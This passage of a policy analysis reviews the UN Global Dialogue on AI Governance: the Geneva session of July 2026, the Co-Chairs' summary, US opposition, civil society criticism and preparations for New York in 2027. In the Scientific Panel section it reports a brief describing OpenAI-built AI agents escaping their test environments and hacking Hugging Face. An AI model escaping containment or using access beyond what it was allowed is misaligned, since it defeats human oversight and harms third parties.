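Both companies had commercial reasons to attend. CSIS points out that the forum lets technology companies improve their reputation and find new business, and that their control of the technology gives them influence outside negotiations between governments. Some developing countries were uneasy about this. The investment Smith recommended would help countries with weak infrastructure, but it could also bring customers to Microsoft, which sells cloud computing. The Group of 77 and Algeria described the same shortage, which supports his diagnosis.

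Civil society's contribution is harder to reconstruct, but CADE reports that its representatives joined governments in calling for inclusive rules that can adapt as the technology changes. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, made more specific demands at the Security Council that week. He said that he and some 200 others, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, had called for international "red lines" against unacceptable AI risks. He also wanted research into ways to verify that countries keep their agreements.

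Policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India spoke at AI Safety Connect, a separate event on the same subject, but no American officials did, according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. Nicolas Miailhe, the event's co-founder, wanted to move faster towards global governance, with full American support.

### How much does the American rejection matter?

CSIS concludes that Washington's stance "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance", because meaningful global governance is difficult without the country that leads in AI. It also expects China to fill the leadership gap. If that happens, the United States could, by staying out, increase the Chinese influence that its AI Action Plan was meant to counter.

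The argument is strongest for safety rules on the most advanced AI systems, because American companies develop many of them and other governments have limited means to make those companies share information or change how they develop their models. The argument is weaker for capacity-building, since China, Spain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were all offering some kind of help. Countries can also learn from one another's laws without American participation, though American money and computing power would still make a large difference to capacity-building.

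CSIS considers the broad participation and the conversations an equally important achievement at this stage. It sees the engagement of developing countries as one of the clearest signals from the launch that they want to help write the rules rather than just follow them. But it also calls resolution 79/325 a "minimum common denominator" and doubts whether the UN is the best place for substantial action when so many governments have to agree.

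According to CSIS, the United States was alone in pushing back at the UN that week. Argentina had also objected in August, dissociating itself from the whole resolution, but most other governments were willing to use the forum. Renan Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington research group, told NBC News that the United States had succeeded in building smaller coalitions, but he expected more capable AI to create more problems that cross borders. Axios sees a disadvantage for the United States: if AI disasters occur, it may be outside any global agreement on how to deal with them.

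Although the United States initially stayed away, an American representative, Katy Strickland, spoke at the Geneva session in July 2026, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*.

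## What did the first session in Geneva produce, and what is planned for New York?

The Global Dialogue held its first session at the Palexpo convention centre in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It produced a summary by the Co-Chairs and a collection of voluntary initiatives. The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its Co-Chairs will have the harder task of getting governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance.

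### How the Co-Chairs prepared the session

Five weeks after the launch, Baerbock appointed the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, as co-chairs in the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Appointment of Co-Chairs* (2025). They spent eight months on thematic, regional and online consultations. Organisations and individuals also sent 1,532 written submissions by the 30 April 2026 deadline, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

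Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Brookings Institution briefing). The two priorities partly overlap. Tammsaar said at the end of the session that many countries lack the capacity to test, audit or oversee AI systems (automatic transcript, United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*). Training regulators would therefore serve both priorities, while cheaper computing power would mainly serve capacity-building.

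The Co-Chairs grouped the seven topics in resolution 79/325 into four themes, which the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- the opportunities and wider implications of AI;
- AI divides between countries, including capacity-building and open-source technology;
- safe AI and the interoperability of different rules;
- human rights, transparency and human oversight.

A government and a representative of another stakeholder group co-chaired each thematic discussion. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows the discussions on opportunities and on AI divides running at the same time on the first afternoon, so a one-person delegation had to miss one. Ministers and other senior officials spoke in plenary on both days. The session still overran, and López said in closing that she hoped there would be more time to hear all the speakers.

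### What Guterres proposed

At the launch, Guterres had described the UN's plans for AI in terms of policy, science and capacity. In Geneva he set out four priorities (automatic transcript, United Nations' *Setting the Scene*):

- Safety: countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common ways to evaluate their risks. Under an AI Child Safety Pledge, companies would test any system that children can use, prevent it from making sexual images of children, and make sure it connects a child in distress to human support.
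- Human rights: people should make high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, and answer for them.
- Capacity: a UN-supported network of centres would share training and expertise, and a Global Fund for AI would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power.
- Transparency: major AI companies should publish the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems, and run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030.

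The environmental demands are new since the launch. Guterres also repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons, but acknowledged that the Global Dialogue covers only civilian AI.

The network had advanced further than the fund. More than 20 states had nominated centres, and a speaker from a Senegalese university that helps lead the work said the centres had already drawn up a framework for cooperation. Guterres said only that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund. Baerbock told reporters that the UN would set up the fund before the New York session, but could not say how large it would be (automatic transcript, United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). She added that money was "hardly the challenge". This is hard to reconcile with Guterres's remark the same morning that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries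 was "a rounding error" compared with private investment in AI infrastructure.

### The Scientific Panel and the American delegation

The Scientific Panel presented its first report at the start of the session. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026), and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The Panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it, but the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the Panel's work.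 The Panel also publishes shorter briefs between its annual reports. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a September brief described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The United States had stayed away from the launch but took part in Geneva at working level. Tanner and colleagues report that Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Her presence did not signal a change of policy. Kratsios, who heads the same office, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

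### What the Co-Chairs' summary says

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the session, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" that they observed:

- AI could do much for sustainable development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
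- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Closing them requires sustained investment, cooperation and access to technology.
- Governments and others must consider human rights, and above all the protection of children, throughout the life cycle of AI systems.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Countries need to cooperate more, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform" for that work.

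None of the four points in the summary gives a government, company or UN agency a task or a deadline. The summary also has limits as a description of opinion, because the Co-Chairs wrote that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes.

"A distinctive convening platform" is a modest description of the UN. China had called the UN the main channel for AI governance, and Guterres had called the Global Dialogue the principal venue for collective attention to AI. The description is closer to the EU's phrase at the launch, "an appropriate forum".

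None of the four areas is devoted to safety, although most groups outside government had ranked it first. Tammsaar said in his closing remarks that participants had discussed a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards, but neither is on the list. Two of the areas include capacity. The list is therefore closer to the priorities of governments than to those of groups outside government.

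López wanted the session to lead to "more than simple speeches". To that end, the Co-Chairs offered the AI Dialogue Partnerships Hub, a website that opened in May and displayed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives from governments and other groups. López said many of these were already under way, so the total is weak evidence of what the Global Dialogue itself caused. UN agencies also presented an expanded directory of their AI work. It revealed a coordination problem, since only 87 of the 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies involved more than one body. The EU had asked for less duplication at the launch.

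### Did states agree on human rights?

The summary makes states look more united on human rights than their statements do. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares the written statements. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Türkiye, Japan and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The post concludes that a global approach based on human rights divides countries.

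Silence is weaker evidence than opposition, since a delegation with a few minutes to speak has to leave things out. The division does not follow the usual blocs, because Japan belongs to the G7 and Uruguay to the Group of 77. Both sides can accept the Co-Chairs' wording because it is only that human rights "be considered", which few governments would reject in public. But it would not settle whether international human rights law should be the standard for national AI rules.

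The scholars see more promise in universal access to AI technology, together with the ability to govern it. They argue that this fits the UN's development work and could lead to commitments. Other evidence supports them. A Russian deputy minister complained in Geneva that model developers, cloud providers and chip makers sometimes restrict access. According to participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, many members of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, also want assurances of continued access to American models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

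Despite agreement that access matters, its terms remain unsettled. The Group of 77 asked at the launch for technology transfer, while the United States wants to sell complete packages of its own technology. Any promise of access would also depend on the governments and companies that control advanced chips and models, and the Global Dialogue cannot force them to keep it.

### Civil society's criticisms

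Five civil society coalitions welcomed the session as an important start. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), however, they write that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented, that discussion of human rights varied across the four themes, and that governments and other participants had few opportunities to engage directly with each other. The last criticism is awkward for a forum distinguished mainly by including both groups. The problem arose even though each thematic discussion had a co-chair from outside government.

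The coalitions asked the Co-Chairs to use the summary to support a precautionary approach to AI and to call for bans or moratoria on certain uses, such as biometric mass surveillance and harmful social scoring. Neither request appears among the summary's four areas of convergence. The Co-Chairs could hardly have reported agreement on such bans when many governments had not even mentioned human rights. But states do not negotiate the summary, so the Co-Chairs could have recorded the demand for bans without endorsing it.

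Participants at a separate Geneva meeting, which the Global Network Initiative helped to organise, were concerned about how the process uses outside contributions. The Initiative's report on the meeting concludes that multilateral AI governance has not shown how stakeholders' contributions shape the results. The UN published the submissions it received, so anyone can compare them with the summary, but the comparison does not show why the Co-Chairs adopted one idea and dropped another.

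Before the session, Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* proposed a test of success: a short list of workstreams, named people to lead them, a reporting cycle and a formal route for outside evidence. It warned that without these, the forum could become a symbolic event. The four areas of convergence include none of them. The Scientific Panel's yearly report provides regular evidence, but no one has to report on what governments do with it.

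### How many people and countries took part

Sources differ on attendance. The UN's FAQ and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* both give over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. EJIL: Talk! gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries.

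The larger figure probably counts registrations. At the closing ceremony, Tammsaar cited "more than 4,200 registered participants" from nearly 170 member states, and some people who register do not attend. EJIL: Talk! links to the UN's FAQ for its numbers, so the UN may have replaced an early registration count with a later count of attendance. The figure of 163 countries is therefore the better one to use. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives a third estimate of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. This estimate comes from an account of what the Co-Chairs said just after the session, and may be a partial count.

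At least 30 member states sent no delegation, although Guterres told the opening ceremony that 193 nations were stepping through the door together. Participation was still far broader than in the seven earlier initiatives that the High-level Advisory Body examined, none of which included 118 of the countries, although attending a two-day meeting is much easier than agreeing to a set of principles.

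Donors paid for some participants from developing countries to attend. The UN's list of contributors names the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry, but does not give amounts. It includes no technology company, so Mishra and Manger's fear that corporate donors would gain influence had not come true in this part of the budget.

### The talks before New York

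On 16 October 2026, the General Assembly's President appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as the next Co-Chairs. Like the previous Co-Chairs, both are their countries' ambassadors to the UN. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) reported Cha's appointment five days later. The New York session will take place back-to-back with the UN's 12th forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. By late November, the UN was accepting donations for travel but had not published a programme or announced how to register.

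Williams and Cha have a harder job than their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, because they must lead the talks on common understandings as well as run the session. They also have less time, with 199 days between their appointment and the session, seven weeks fewer than their predecessors had. However, the talks could probably continue over the summer, because the common understandings are meant for the review of the Global Digital Compact, which starts in September 2027 at the earliest.

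The Global Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum", according to the UN's FAQ. That is true of the sessions, but governments will still have to bargain over any text they all accept. The United States saw no need for common understandings in 2025, and Kratsios's warning in September 2026 suggests that it will resist anything resembling a step towards global rules. China took the opposite position at the same Security Council meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the two countries still reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, so they can agree on a specific risk while disagreeing about the UN's role.

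China has also continued to build WAICO, the organisation it promoted at the launch. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that none were Western and few were African. Its membership does not yet rival the UN forum's, but it gives China another place to pursue its plans if the New York talks go badly.

Protecting children may be easier to agree on than access to technology. The Co-Chairs' summary includes it, the EU stressed it in its Geneva statement (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026), and in June G7 leaders called for a safer digital space for minors. Tammsaar thought countries could put aside their ideological and political differences on it. An agreement limited to children would leave out most of what the seven topics cover, but would give companies and national regulators something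 specific to work from.

Civil society groups want a say before governments settle the priorities. The five coalitions asked the new Co-Chairs to continue online and regional consultations, to help people from developing countries get visas, and to attend the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting that falls about halfway between the two sessions. Visas matter more for New York than for Geneva because participants will have to enter the United States.

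### Will there be a third session?

The New York session is due in May 2027, at least four months before the high-level review of the Compact. States placed the review in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and the UN's FAQ confirms this. Tanner and colleagues incorrectly write that the session and the review coincide. The confusion is understandable because both are due in 2027 and Tammsaar mentioned them together when he spoke to reporters in Geneva.

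The UN General Assembly decided to convene the Global Dialogue "annually", with no end date, so participants in the Brookings discussion were also wrong to say that it currently has a mandate to meet only once more. The mistake probably comes from the resolution's next paragraph, quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which says the sessions would "initially" take place in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. No session after New York has a fixed year and place, but if the sessions keep alternating, the third would be in Geneva in 2028.

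The Scientific Panel's members serve three-year terms, but the participants described this as the Panel's own remit when they contrasted it with the forum. The Assembly may consider the future of both bodies at the review, so the Panel's future is no more secure than the forum's. If the Assembly makes no decision, the forum would still be due to meet annually, although someone would have to find a venue and money for 2028.

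Guterres's successor will influence how much effect the mandate has. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that a new Secretary-General cannot abolish a forum that the General Assembly created, but could make it a lower priority. The forum's weak funding would make that easy.
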